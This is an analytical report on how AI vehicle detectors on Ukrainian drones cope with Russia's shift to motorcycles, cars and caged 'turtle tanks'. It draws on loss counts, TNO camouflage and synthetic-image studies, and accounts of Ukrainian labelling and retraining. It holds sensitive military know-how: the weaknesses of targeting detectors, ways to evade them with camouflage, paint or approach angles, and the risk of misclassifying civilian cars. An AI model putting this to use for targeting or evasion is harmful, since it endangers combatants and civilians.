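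Light vehicles probably make up less of the traffic than of the wrecks. If 75 percent of the vehicles that drive to the front are light, and the Russians lose them at three times the rate of armour, they make up 90 percent of losses:

(0.75 × 3) / (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1) = 0.90

Axe's own estimate for vehicles in use was much lower than 90 percent. In spring 2025 he wrote in Trench Art that unarmoured civilian vehicles made up a growing share, "perhaps even a majority", of Russian battlefield transport, and that they broke down or were destroyed faster than combat vehicles.

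Other biases work in the opposite direction. A vehicle that no pilot or detector notices seldom appears in a loss count, so if light vehicles are harder to spot, the counts understate their losses. A wrecked motorcycle is also easier to overlook than a burnt-out tank, which can stand in a field for months while several drones film it.

A national percentage may also not match any actual sector of the front. Trench Art's *It Has Cost Russia Exactly One Armored Truck* reports that an analyst could find only one armoured truck among the visible Russian losses in the Sumy region, because the attackers moved on foot, by motorcycle and by quad bike. In Zaporizhzhia that spring, a single assault group had around 40 armoured vehicles. In November 2026 Сизов reported an attempted assault near Pokrovsk that used both armour and motorcycles. A detector's overall recall could therefore differ widely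 between brigades that use the same model.

### How motorcycles and cars became standard

By May 2024 Ukrainian troops were seeing more assaults on motorcycles, buggies and golf carts, and in unarmoured Ural trucks fitted with anti-drone cages. In the opinion piece *How Battlefield Motorcycles and ‘Turtle Tanks’ Expose the Weaknesses of Russia’s Army*, Kuzan (2024) took this as a sign that Russia was running short of armour. Evans and colleagues report that Russia's Central Grouping of Forces began using motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles in combat near Pokrovsk in the summer of 2024, several months before the neighbouring Southern Grouping did so near Kurakhove. Attacks in Ladas, small Soviet-designed saloons, were isolated at first but had become standard practice by January 2025, according to Euromaidan Press.

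By May 2025, motorcyclists near Pokrovsk were attacking in columns of eight, with jammers at the front, middle and rear. Larger assaults involved up to a hundred motorcycles. When a motorcycle carried two riders, one drove and the other fired. In one attack that April, Russian forces lost 96 motorcycles and a smaller number of fighting vehicles, according to a tally in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 17, 2025* (2025).

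At first soldiers bought their own motorcycles or got them from volunteer groups. The Russian Defence Ministry later set up training courses and planned to issue motorcycles as standard equipment. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2025) repeats claims from Russian military channels that Russia bought over 40,000 Chinese-made motorcycles in 2024 and that its forces had received 20,000 of them. One channel gave a target of 120,000 motorcycles, 30,000 all-terrain vehicles and 12,000 buggies by the end of 2025, and another mentioned up to 200,000 motorcycles and 60,000 other light vehicles. These targets differ by 80,000 motorcycles, so they are weak evidence of how many reached the front, and the purchase total doesn't show how many were used in assaults.

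ISW attributes the move to lighter vehicles to Ukrainian drones, which were hitting armoured vehicles almost everywhere near the front, and to Russia's inability to sustain the armour losses it had suffered in late 2023 and 2024. Motorcycles cross the exposed ground faster and force Ukrainian crews to use about one drone on each. Evans and colleagues add that commanders may have wanted to save armour for later.

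Later evidence points to drones more than to the shortage of armour as the reason for the move to lighter vehicles. Euromaidan Press' *The Russians replaced more than 9,000 destroyed vehicles* cites the Czech analyst Jakub Janovsky, who found in January 2026 that Russia had about as many infantry carriers in service as at the start of the invasion. Russia had almost emptied its stores to replace its losses, but it left most of the vehicles parked. The armour could return if the Russians find a better defence against drones, or when conditions suit it. ISW saw armour use increase again in April 2025, possibly because the ground was drying. A developer who retrained a model only for motorcycles and cars would risk making it less accurate on tanks when they returned.

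### An unchanged model with a new mix

To isolate the effect of class-mix shift, take an invented detector with a recall of 0.85 on armour and 0.50 on light vehicles. With s as the share of light vehicles:

Overall recall = (1 − s) × 0.85 + s × 0.50

At a light share of 25 percent, this gives 0.6375 + 0.125, or about 0.76. At 90 percent, it gives 0.085 + 0.45, or about 0.54. The detector finds tanks as well as before but misses almost half of all vehicles instead of about a quarter. A developer who kept testing it on labelled images with the old mix would still measure 0.76.

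The size of the fall depends heavily on which count supplies the shares:

| Source of the share | Period | Light share | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trench Art | About May 2024 | 25% | 0.76 |
| Jones | February 2024 | 50% | 0.68 |
| General Staff | 2024 | 64% | 0.63 |
| Jones | February 2025 | 77% | 0.58 |
| General Staff | May 2025 | 89% | 0.54 |
| Trench Art | May 2025 | 90% | 0.54 |
| General Staff | Winter 2025–26 | 94% | 0.52 |

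Recall falls by about 23 points with the Trench Art percentages, but by nine or ten points with either Jones's counts or the General Staff's from 2024 to May 2025. More than half of the 23-point fall therefore comes from the 25 percent starting figure, whose origin is unknown.

The number of missed vehicles can grow much faster than recall falls. If the vehicles in Jones's totals had passed in front of the camera, the detector would have missed about 120 in February 2024 and about 460 a year later, mainly because there were three times as many vehicles.

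Using one recall figure for all light vehicles is a simplification. Trucks are large, and any Ukrainian training set from 2022 would have contained many of them, so a real detector might find trucks nearly as well as armour. Because the winter figure consists mostly of trucks, recall would then fall much less than the table suggests. Motorcycles would probably lower recall more, especially if the model has no class for them.

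The ZIR targeting system for FPV drones apparently had this gap. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* lists its classes as infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks, although it refers to seven types rather than eight. Motorcycles and buggies are missing. The software might still report a motorcycle's riders as infantry, which would be enough for a pilot choosing a target. If the invented detector missed motorcycles entirely, and they made up 30 of the 90 percentage points of light vehicles, its overall recall would fall from 0.54 to 0.39. Correcting for the new proportions can't fix this, because the model has no class for motorcycles.

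Recall per vehicle can also understate how well a detector spots an attack. If recall is 0.50 and errors are independent, the chance of missing all eight motorcycles in a column is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 percent. Real errors are not independent, since the same dust and light affect the whole column, but the software is still much more likely to detect the assault than to mark every motorcycle.

### Small vehicles, few pixels

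Motorcycles are also harder to detect because they are smaller. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a tank seven metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 2,450 pixels (70 by 35). A Lada about four metres long covers roughly 640 (40 by 16), and a motorcycle covers about 160 (20 by 8), about a fifteenth as many as the tank.

Many detectors shrink each frame before analysing it, to save computing time. If the software reduces a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, the tank measures about 23 by 12 pixels, but the motorcycle measures only 7 by 3. In a typical YOLO model, the finest feature map has one position for every 8 by 8 pixels of input, so the whole motorcycle would fit inside one position, mixed with the track and grass around it. Developers can avoid this by processing the frame at full size, but a cheap chip would struggle to handle nine times as many pixels in flight.

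Flying closer also helps but leaves less time. Through the same camera, a motorcycle at about 230 metres appears as long as a tank at 800 metres. A drone approaching at 72 km/h covers 800 metres in 40 seconds and 230 metres in about 11. ZIR's published recognition range of 150 to 800 metres, depending on the type of target, fits this pattern, although the article doesn't list distances by target type.

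Test scoring also penalizes small objects more for the same error in box placement. Evaluators commonly accept a detector's box only if the area it shares with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two cover. If the detector places its box four pixels too far to one side, that ratio is still 0.79 for the tank but falls to 0.33 for the motorcycle. The evaluator would then record a missed motorcycle and a false alarm, even though a pilot could easily see which object the box marked. A published recall figure for small vehicles can therefore understate how useful the detector is.

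### Civilian cars

Cars are comparatively easy to find because they are larger than motorcycles and ordinary photographs provide many training examples. It is harder to tell whether a car is military or civilian, because assault troops use the same cars as residents.

More images can't help a model distinguish military cars from civilian cars that look the same. If 100 nearly identical images show white Ladas on one road, 80 carrying soldiers and 20 carrying civilians, the best a model trained on them can do is assign every car a military probability of about 0.8. With 10,000 images from the same road, it would estimate that probability more precisely but still be unable to pick out the civilians. On another road, where soldiers use only five cars in 100, the same model would still assign 0.8 and would be wrong about almost every car it classified as military.

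A car doesn't show which army is using it either. In Perpetua's November 2024 count, around half of the 65 Ukrainian losses were trucks and cars, which Ukrainian units use to carry troops and supplies. Another seven of the 163 vehicles counted that day were civilian or of unknown origin. Perpetua had time to study the footage, but a drone's software has only a fraction of a second for each frame.

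Some cars show visible signs of military use, such as a welded cage, a jammer on the roof or soldiers climbing out with rifles, and a detector could learn to recognise these. For a closed, unmodified car, the useful evidence comes from context, such as whether it is driving in a column with motorcycles or has come from a known Russian position. A commander can also declare a stretch of road closed to civilians and treat every car there as hostile, whatever it looks like, but this rule would misclassify a resident who stayed behind and tries to drive out.

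## Laboratory tests of detectors on vehicles with unfamiliar appearance

The closest substitute for a test on caged tanks comes from TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on photographs of uncovered military vehicles, then tested it on real photographs of vehicles under branches, nets and special camouflage covers. Its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100.

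The score is mean average precision, or mAP. For each class, evaluators gradually lower the confidence threshold and record precision and recall at each step. Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over the classes. A predicted box counts as correct only if it has the right class and overlaps the hand-drawn box enough. The lenient version, mAP50, requires an overlap ratio of at least 0.5. Stein and colleagues used a stricter version, which averages the results for ten minimum overlap ratios from 0.5 to 0.95.

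mAP depends on whether a detector labels vehicles correctly as well as whether it finds them, so a score of 56.8 doesn't mean that it finds 56.8 percent of the vehicles. If a detector draws good boxes around all 20 Leopard 2 tanks in a test but labels eight of them as American M1A2s, its recall for the Leopard class is only 60 percent, even though it found every tank, and the M1A2 class gains eight false alarms.

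### Branches, nets and covers

The training set had 15 classes with 24 photographs each. The team could find photographs of camouflaged examples for only seven of the classes: the T-90, Leopard 2 and M1A2 tanks, the CV90 infantry fighting vehicle, the PzH 2000 and M109 howitzers, and the Fennek wheeled scout car. The T-90 is the only Russian vehicle among them.

The table gives the scores for three versions of the detector. The first trained only on bare vehicles. The other two also trained on photographs overlaid with either black bars or computer-generated camouflage. Multispectral covers are meant to hide a vehicle from infrared sensors as well as from the eye.

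| Camouflage in the test | Test images | Bare vehicles only | With black bars added | With edited camouflage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral | 69 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |

The detector trained on bare vehicles lost 32.5 points when vehicles were covered with foliage, 26.2 with netting and 11.2 with multispectral covers. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to shape, since branches and nets break up the outline and hide edges, while a multispectral cover changes the surface but leaves most contours in place. If they are right, this detector relied more on contours than on surface texture.

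Most of the loss probably comes from confusing one vehicle type with another. The test photographs are mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle usually remains clearly visible, and six of the seven classes share a similar layout of barrel, turret, hull and tracks. Analysts of turtle tank footage also had difficulty telling vehicle types apart. A net would presumably lower the score of a model with one broad class for armoured vehicles by less than 26 points, but the study gives no score for such a model.

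The numbers are also less precise than they look. The foliage test has about 13 photographs per class, so one missed vehicle changes a class's recall by seven or eight points. The team trained each version three times, and the bare-trained detector's netting score had a standard deviation of 3.3 points across the runs. But all three runs used the same test photographs, so that figure doesn't show how much the score would vary with different photographs. The multispectral test covers only four classes, which leaves fewer similar vehicles to confuse, so its loss of 11.2 points may be too low.

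The bare and camouflaged photographs also show different vehicles in different places. Crews often put up nets where they expect to stay for a while, such as at the edge of a wood, so some of the 26 points may come from the background and the light. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid this problem by testing detectors on synthetic images in which only one thing changes at a time. A researcher could edit a cage onto several hundred drone pictures of bare tanks and compare the detector's scores with and without it. The result would depend on how realistic the cages looked, but the scene, distance and light would be the same in each pair.

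Without such a test, the netting result is the best available guide to how cages affect detectors. It should apply best to cages that crews draped with nets. A plain roof cage hides less of the tank than a net does, so it probably reduces detection performance less. A sheet-metal shell hides more, so it probably reduces performance more, partly because the detector would miss some tanks altogether.

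### Mesh, bars and solid sheets

Another TNO test hints at whether mesh or solid sheeting harms recognition more. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) laid artificial patterns over photographs of 18 vehicle types, including the T-62, T-72, T-90 and BMP-1, and increased the covered share of the picture from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five percentage points. Most of the models tested were versions of CLIP, which matches pictures with written descriptions. The models had to name the vehicle but did not have to draw a box around it.

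The team's robustness score is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage, divided by the accuracy on clean pictures:

Robustness = average accuracy at 0–100% coverage / accuracy at 0% coverage

One of the stronger models, with 81 percent accuracy on clean pictures, had a robustness of 60.4 percent against small specks and 62.2 percent against thin streaks like rain. Larger shapes affected it less, with a robustness of 78.8 percent against a solid block that spread from one side, 81.1 percent against six thick bars and 76.7 percent against scattered squares. With about 80 percent of the picture covered, the bars reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points and the streaks by 60.2.

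If cages have an effect similar to that of the test patterns, wire mesh would impair detection more than a solid plate that hides the same share of the tank, because fine patterns interrupt every contour while a plate leaves the uncovered parts intact. But mesh hides much less in practice. Seen straight on, fencing with three-millimetre wire at five-centimetre spacing covers about 12 percent of what lies behind it, while a steel shell covers nearly everything. The test patterns also covered the background, which a cage doesn't do.

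The type of network made a large difference to robustness. Two older CLIP models had the same 34.8 percent accuracy on clean pictures, but when specks were added, the transformer's robustness was 60.0 percent and the convolutional network's was 38.2 percent. The detector in the netting test also used a transformer. Many small detectors that run on cheap drone chips are convolutional, so a net or mesh could reduce their accuracy more than that test suggests.

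Van Woerden and colleagues also warn that training on a few clean photographs can reduce robustness. When they retrained only the last stage of one model, its accuracy on clean pictures rose from 55.6 to 88.0 percent, but its robustness to specks fell from 54.0 to 36.0 percent. Robustness here is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage divided by the accuracy on clean pictures, so part of the fall comes from the higher starting point. The average accuracy itself rose slightly, from about 30 percent (0.540 × 55.6) to 32 percent (0.360 × 88.0). Because this gain was only about 2 points, compared with 32 on clean pictures, a developer who tested the model only on clean pictures would greatly overestimate the improvement.

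### Retraining on edited photographs

Stein and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy without training the detector on any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They gave an image-editing model, Qwen Image Edit, written instructions to add foliage, a net or a multispectral cover to the vehicles in the 360 training photographs, which produced 1,080 edited photographs. Each edited photograph kept the class label of the original. Separate software drew a new box around the vehicle, and people corrected the software's mistakes.

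A mix of one-quarter edited and three-quarters real photographs worked best. It recovered 62 percent of the accuracy lost to foliage and 55 percent of that lost to netting, without measurably reducing accuracy on bare vehicles. The team seems to have chosen this mix by looking at the test results, so the gains are probably slightly overstated.

Training still required real photographs. A detector trained only on Qwen's edited pictures scored 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles, slightly less than the detector trained only on bare ones. The score was 30.0 with pictures from a second editing model, Flux. Stein and colleagues think the detector learned to rely on flaws in the edited pictures that real photographs don't have. Removing the roughly 10 percent of pictures with obvious faults, such as a missing barrel, made no meaningful difference.

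The black bars were a test of whether the added camouflage had to look real. They covered 20 to 40 percent of each altered picture and looked nothing like a net, but they raised the netting score by 8.1 points, compared with 14.4 for edited camouflage. They raised the foliage score by only 4.5 points, compared with 20.1 for edited camouflage. A slatted cage looks more like bars than foliage does, so a developer might get a useful part of the benefit for caged vehicles from this crude method, which needs no image-editing model.

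The method failed at first on multispectral covers, where the edited pictures lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. Qwen's versions of these covers looked unrealistic, probably because general image collections contain few of them. The team then adjusted Qwen with 14 real photographs of vehicles under such covers, each paired with a copy from which Qwen had removed the cover. The score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when half of the training pictures were edited. That is 4.4 points better than with no edited pictures, but the evidence is weak because there were only 69 test images. The larger share of edited pictures also reduced the gains on foliage and netting.

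A new kind of vehicle armour would resemble the multispectral case, because an editing model made before the armour appeared can't have learned from pictures of it. The editing models in the study date from 2025, so they could not have been used when the first turtle tanks appeared. But with more than a dozen turtle tank sightings in the first month or so, fourteen usable photographs might have been available within weeks, although the designs varied and much of the footage was poor. Stein and colleagues made and adjusted the pictures on single graphics cards, so a small company could afford the hardware. They don't report how long the whole process took.

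The tests also did not measure how retraining affects false alarms in scenes without military vehicles. A model that has learned to find tanks under branches might also mistake bushes for tanks, and one trained on vehicles with shed-like shells might do the same with sheds. The robotics expert Geert De Cubber made a similar point to RFE/RL in June 2026, saying that a model trained to recognise military buses shouldn't label school buses as military. Before using a retrained model on a strike drone, a developer would need to test it on plenty of footage of ordinary farms, woods and roads.

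### The first few photographs of a vehicle

In an earlier TNO study, *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) measured how much generated pictures help when only a few real ones exist. They apparently used the same collection of training photographs as Stein and colleagues, again with 15 vehicle classes. They trained one detector on eight real photographs per class and another on 24.

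They used the same photographs to adjust a separate version of FLUX, an image generator, for each class. Software first wrote a caption for every photograph, and the team trained each version on the pictures and captions for its class. A language model then wrote new captions, which the team used to generate 150 pictures per class. These showed entirely new scenes, unlike the edited photographs. The team also tried pictures rendered from 3D models, and a version of FLUX guided by outlines taken from those models.

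The scores below are mAP50 on 449 real test photographs, averaged over three runs. They are not directly comparable with the stricter scores for camouflaged vehicles.

| Training pictures | 8 real per class | 24 real per class |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and guided generated | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and 3D renderings | 77.8 | 87.9 |
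| Real, guided generated and 3D renderings | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The generated pictures added 8.0 points when the detector had eight real photographs per class, but only 2.8 when it had 24. Increasing the real photographs from eight to 24 per class added 20.2 points, far more than the 150 generated pictures did. With the combination of synthetic pictures in the bottom row, the detector with eight real photographs per class reached 82.7, almost matching the one trained on only 24 real photographs per class.

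This suggests that synthetic pictures are most useful for adding a vehicle to a recognition model in the first days or weeks after it is seen, when there are very few real images. The 3D renderings helped more than the unguided generated pictures, and a shed-like shell should be easy to model in many variants because it consists mostly of flat panels.

The guided version would also suit drones better. Without guidance, FLUX tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly to the side, even when the caption specified another angle. This mattered little here because the test photographs had similar views. For drone footage, a developer would need pictures from above, and the outlines of a 3D model can enforce that angle.

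However, none of these scores measures distribution shift, because the training and test photographs came from the same kinds of source and the vehicles had not changed in between. The study shows how quickly a detector can learn a class from a few examples, but recognising a familiar tank that suddenly looks different requires more than that.

### From close-up photographs to drone video

Camouflaged vehicles are harder to detect when they are also small in the picture. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of ready-made detectors on military footage that the models' developers could not have used for training. The 3,316 frames came from drones in France and ground cameras in Norway. The vehicles included T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 fighting vehicles and MT-LB carriers,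 all in use in Ukraine. The task was easier than in the other TNO tests because the detectors only had to report a "person" or a "vehicle".

The detectors still did poorly on the drone footage, where the best mAP50 was 18.7. After the team retrained them on VisDrone, a collection of civilian drone images from Chinese cities, the best score rose to 27.1. By the stricter measure, no detector reached 10 on small objects seen from the air, meaning those with an area of less than 32 by 32 pixels. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a motorcycle falls well below that limit, while a tank covers just over twice that area.

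Part of the low score has little practical importance. The hand-drawn reference boxes included the tank's barrel, but the detectors' boxes sometimes left it out, so the evaluation counted good detections as inaccurate. All the drone footage came from one site, so the effect of the drone's view is hard to separate from that of the location.

A Ukrainian developer would probably get much better results, because these detectors had no training on military footage from drones, while Ukrainian companies can train on video from the front. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on the right kind of images is still essential. Their results also show that scores from close-up photographs can't safely be applied to drones. In a close-up, a net makes the detector mistake a Leopard for an M1A2. From 500 metres, the same net might push the detector's confidence below the threshold, so that it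 doesn't report the vehicle at all. No published study seems to have tested distance and covering together.

Other tests use drone images but change something other than the vehicle. Eker (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, converted ordinary colour drone images into artificial infrared ones and used them to train detectors. This improved detection on two sets of infrared drone images that the translation software had not been trained on, though real infrared images from those sets would have worked better. The study is evidence that synthetic images can help with detecting vehicles from above.

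In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) used 1,700 drone images of tanks, artillery and other military objects. The "thermal" and "night vision" pictures are ordinary photographs with altered colours, and the team trained a separate model on each version. Each model was therefore tested on the same kind of picture it was trained on, so the study does not show how well a detector recognises vehicles with an unfamiliar appearance.

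The mAP50 was 68.0 for the false-thermal pictures and 60.3 for the grey ones. The false-thermal pictures were the grey ones with stronger contrast and a colour scale, so they contained no new information about the objects. If changes in colour and contrast, or chance differences in training, can move a score by almost eight points, a gap of four or five points between two training methods is weak evidence that one is better.

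None of the models in these tests is known to be in Ukrainian use. Most of the directly relevant work comes from TNO, and the two studies of synthetic pictures share much of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other. There is fairly strong evidence that covering a vehicle can greatly reduce a detector's ability to identify its type, and that training on suitable pictures can restore part of that ability. The evidence isn't enough to estimate how much recall a Ukrainian reconnaissance model loses when a Russian crew fits a cage to a vehicle.

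### Misleading patterns and movement

Crews can also use paint to fool a detector, but no published test seems to cover zebra-striped trucks. Engineers quoted by RFE/RL and in UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) expect a model to perform worse on stripes it has not trained on, but neither source reports a measurement.

The closest experiment involves boats. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) examines how a port could spot uncrewed attack boats that look harmless. In one part of the study, computer-designed patterns added to images of such boats hid a minority of them from the detector. The patterns worked less well against a detector of a different design from the one used to create them. In 420 attempts, they never made the detector report a fishing or pleasure boat instead. The test was small and entirely digital, so it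 doesn't rule out that a better pattern could do this, and it doesn't show how any pattern would look on a real hull.

Radar can still track a boat that is hidden from the camera, and a moving object that the camera can't identify is reason for an alarm. A boat rebuilt to look like a fishing vessel is harder to catch, because the camera system assigns it a plausible class and radar also detects an object there. Reifschneider compared the class assigned by the camera system with the boat's movement. The software first learned how fast harmless boats of each class usually travel and how quickly they approach places such as berths. It then raised an alarm when a boat exceeded either limit for its class.

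The speed at which a boat gets closer to a target, called its closing rate, depends on its direction:

Closing rate = speed × cos(angle between its course and the target)

For boats that looked like pleasure craft, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. When such a boat headed straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, the closing-rate check detected 94 to 95 percent of attacks, while the speed check detected about 12 percent, because many pleasure boats travel that fast when passing by.

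An attacker can avoid both limits by slowing down or approaching at an angle. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct course, the closing rate is only 10 knots, and the two checks together caught 27 percent of the boats. Staying below the closing-rate limit slows the attack, however, and a boat starting six nautical miles out needs about 31 minutes to arrive. It can also turn towards the port at the last moment, which leaves the defenders about half a minute of warning.

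The other difficulty is false alarms. Using both checks, the software flagged 4.9 percent of all harmless approaches but 12.3 percent of those by pleasure craft, the class that a fast attack boat would most plausibly imitate. If ten of every 1,000 boats that looked like pleasure craft were hostile and headed straight in, the system would catch about nine of them and raise around 122 false alarms, so only about 7 percent of its alarms would be real.

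Reifschneider simulated all the attacks by taking recorded tracks of harmless boats in the United States and replacing the last part of each with an attack. The tracks came from ship transponders, which stood in for radar. The high detection rates are therefore best used to compare the checks, and they would probably be lower with real radar and boats that vary their speed.

On land, the most useful part of this is the alarm for moving objects that the detector can't classify. Movement distinguishes a turtle tank from a farm shed, since a tank driving at 18 km/h moves 50 pixels in one second at 10 centimetres per pixel. If the detector finds no vehicle but other software detects movement, that software can send the clip to an analyst. The same would work for a truck whose paint hides it from the detector. The drone's camera also moves, so the software must first subtract that motion from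 the picture. Animals, dust and branches in the wind would still cause false alarms.

A small drone also lacks the port's radar. Reifschneider's method is hard to deceive because an attacker who changes a boat's appearance can't change what the radar measures. On a drone, the vehicle's class and movement would normally both come from the same camera. A painted truck still moves across the picture, but the movement check fails if the tracking software can't follow a vehicle with an odd pattern.

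Comparing a vehicle's class with its speed and direction would work less well on land than at sea. A boat can approach a port from many directions, so a straight, fast run stands out, whereas residents and assault groups may drive the same road at the same speed. Deciding which speeds and directions are suspicious would require records of normal civilian traffic near the front, which would go out of date whenever the front moved or people left. Speed and direction would be more informative off the road, where several motorcycles crossing a field towards a Ukrainian trench are unlikely to be civilian.

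In ordinary video, a detector can recognize a stationary vehicle, such as a tank waiting under a net at the edge of a wood, only by its appearance, because there is no movement to detect.

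## Developers' and officials' accounts of relabelling and retraining

Ukrainian developers have far more footage to retrain on than TNO's researchers had. To add a new vehicle form to a model, someone still has to notice the vehicle, collect and label images of it, retrain and test the model, and deliver it to the servers or drones that use it, and each step adds to the retraining lag.

No public account seems to follow a single vehicle form through the whole process. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, gave the fullest description of the separate steps in her March 2025 CSIS study, and officials and developers have since added details. The turtle tank, first filmed on 8 April 2024, is a useful example for illustrating the steps, although nobody has said publicly how Ukrainian developers dealt with it.

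### From roadside cameras to drone video

Avengers' developers had to replace their training images soon after they started. Volunteers began the project at the start of the invasion, when Russian columns were moving along Ukraine's main roads. They collected footage from fixed roadside cameras, labelled the vehicles and trained models to recognise them. After Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, the footage and the models became less useful. The team switched to drone video, which showed vehicles from other angles and at varying sizes and resolutions.

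Vehicles such as the T-72 hadn't changed, but they looked different because the camera had moved from the roadside to the air. The team's response included common labelling rules, a structured collection of images and a protected place to train models, which should also make later retraining easier. CSIS doesn't say how long the change took.

### Noticing and collecting a new form

People probably notice a new vehicle form before the software can recognise it. Reconnaissance drones stream video to Vezha, where several operators can watch the same stream. They log what they find, such as the position of a tank, and add a screenshot and a point on the digital map. In early 2025 people still did most of this classifying and logging, so an operator who saw a moving shed in April 2024 could have logged it within minutes. Developers would presumably then have heard about it, but no source describes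 how operators report an unfamiliar vehicle to them.

The software could also delay this step. Vezha's algorithms help rank video streams by activity, and streams over fairly empty fields get low priority. If the detector misses a lone vehicle with an unfamiliar shape, the software may treat the stream as empty, and fewer people will watch it. The first turtle tank led a column of ordinary armour, which would have kept the stream's priority high. A disguised truck alone on a farm track would be easier to overlook.

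Once developers know about the new form, they need more images of it. Most of the frames in the Avengers dataset come from Delta, the military's battle-management system, which includes Vezha. Breaking Defense, which interviewed Bondar for *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, reports that volunteers also search Telegram and other social media for pictures of Russian vehicles.

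Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones collect many terabytes of footage every day. But units keep it in many separate databases, and developers, drone makers and military insiders told the outlet that the footage's quality was very inconsistent. In LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026), a journalist raised a complaint from manufacturers that some soldiers are reluctant to share footage because they don't know whether they are allowed to. Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, replied that soldiers needn't worry as long as the data falls within their duties and access rights.

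Only a tiny part of the footage has labels. Ritters (2026), in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*, put the archive open to allies at more than two million hours of drone video, with over five terabytes added every day. The ministry's labelled dataset contains five million frames. If both figures describe the same archive, it has one labelled frame for every 24 minutes of video:

2,000,000 hours × 60 / 5,000,000 frames = 24 minutes per frame

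Labelling every frame would be pointless because neighbouring frames look almost the same. But if annotators took one frame every 24 minutes, they would catch only about one in twelve of the turtle tanks that stayed in view for two minutes. Someone therefore has to pick out unusual vehicles deliberately, but no source describes who does this or how.

### Labelling a tank that looks like a shed

When the invasion began, no commercial product could classify Russian equipment in drone video, so the Avengers team set out to build models to help analysts label it. The models themselves needed labelled images, and the ministry didn't have enough staff to produce them, so volunteers and private companies did much of the work. The team wrote rules on matters such as resolution, season and metadata to keep their labels consistent. Bondar told Breaking Defense that volunteers also have to use the government's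 tags and categories.

Models that help with labelling save time on familiar vehicles but can cause errors on new ones. Usually, the model proposes boxes and a person corrects them. The model might correctly box four bare tanks in a frame but miss the turtle tank beside them. If a tired volunteer accepts the four boxes without adding a fifth, the next round of training teaches the model to treat the turtle tank as background. It is unclear whether Avengers' annotators work this way, but the risk is a good reason to have a second person check frames from any sector where a new modification has appeared.

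The published descriptions of the labelling rules don't specify which class a turtle tank belongs to. Annotators could label it a tank, an armoured vehicle or something new, and disagreement between them would lower the model's scores. If half of them chose "tank" and half chose "armoured vehicle", a model trained on their labels would give each class a probability of about 0.5. Even when multiplied by an object score of 0.9, that would give a final score of about 0.45, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would not report the vehicle.

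Relabelling old images can take much longer than labelling new ones. If one in ten of the five million frames shows a tank, and the developers decide to separate caged tanks from bare ones, annotators have to look at 500,000 frames. At five seconds per frame, that takes about 694 hours, or just under a working week for a team of 20. Drawing boxes on 3,000 frames of a new form, at 30 seconds each, takes 25 hours. An outside expert told RFE/RL that a model would need thousands of images to learn a new paint scheme, so 3,000 is a reasonable number.

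The 25-hour estimate leaves out finding the frames, removing blurred and repeated ones, and checking the labels. It therefore may not contradict the account of a developer of AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Walrus. Walrus told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning the data, along with training the model, is always the most expensive and time-consuming part of the work. For a rare vehicle, finding the frames probably takes longest. About a month after the first turtle tank appeared, observers had logged just over a dozen sightings. Taking 200 frames from each would give nearly 3,000 images, but most would be near-copies of one another.

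Developers disagree about how much label quality matters compared with the amount of data. Walrus considers good data and labels far more important than model quality. Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, credits its results to consistent, high-quality training and to the "millions" of videos it trained on. Walrus's view seems more useful for a new vehicle form, because no amount of video recorded before April 2024 would include turtle tanks. Synthetic images could fill part of the gap, as they did in TNO's tests, but no Ukrainian developer is known to have used them for caged or shed-covered tanks.

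### Training and validation

The Avengers team found that several small, specialised models analysed drone video much more accurately than one large model. Each small model is trained for a particular kind of footage, such as video from one type of drone. Bondar told Breaking Defense that developers often also tailor the data to a single sector of the front. Another National Guard developer, who uses the name Jack, told Euromaidan Press that tracking in thermal video at night and in ordinary video by day requires separate training and testing.

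Using many small models has drawbacks when a new vehicle appears. Suppose developers have 300 usable images of turtle tanks, 50 from each of six types of drone. A single large model could train on all 300, but each specialised model would have only the 50 from its own type of drone. Developers can add images from the other types, though this gives up some of the benefit of specialising. They also have to retrain and test six models. Each small model is quicker to update, but the last of the six may be ready later than a single large model would have been.

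Outside companies never receive the ministry's images. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that companies submit their training and validation code to a secure platform, which trains the model. Only the finished model leaves the government's computers.

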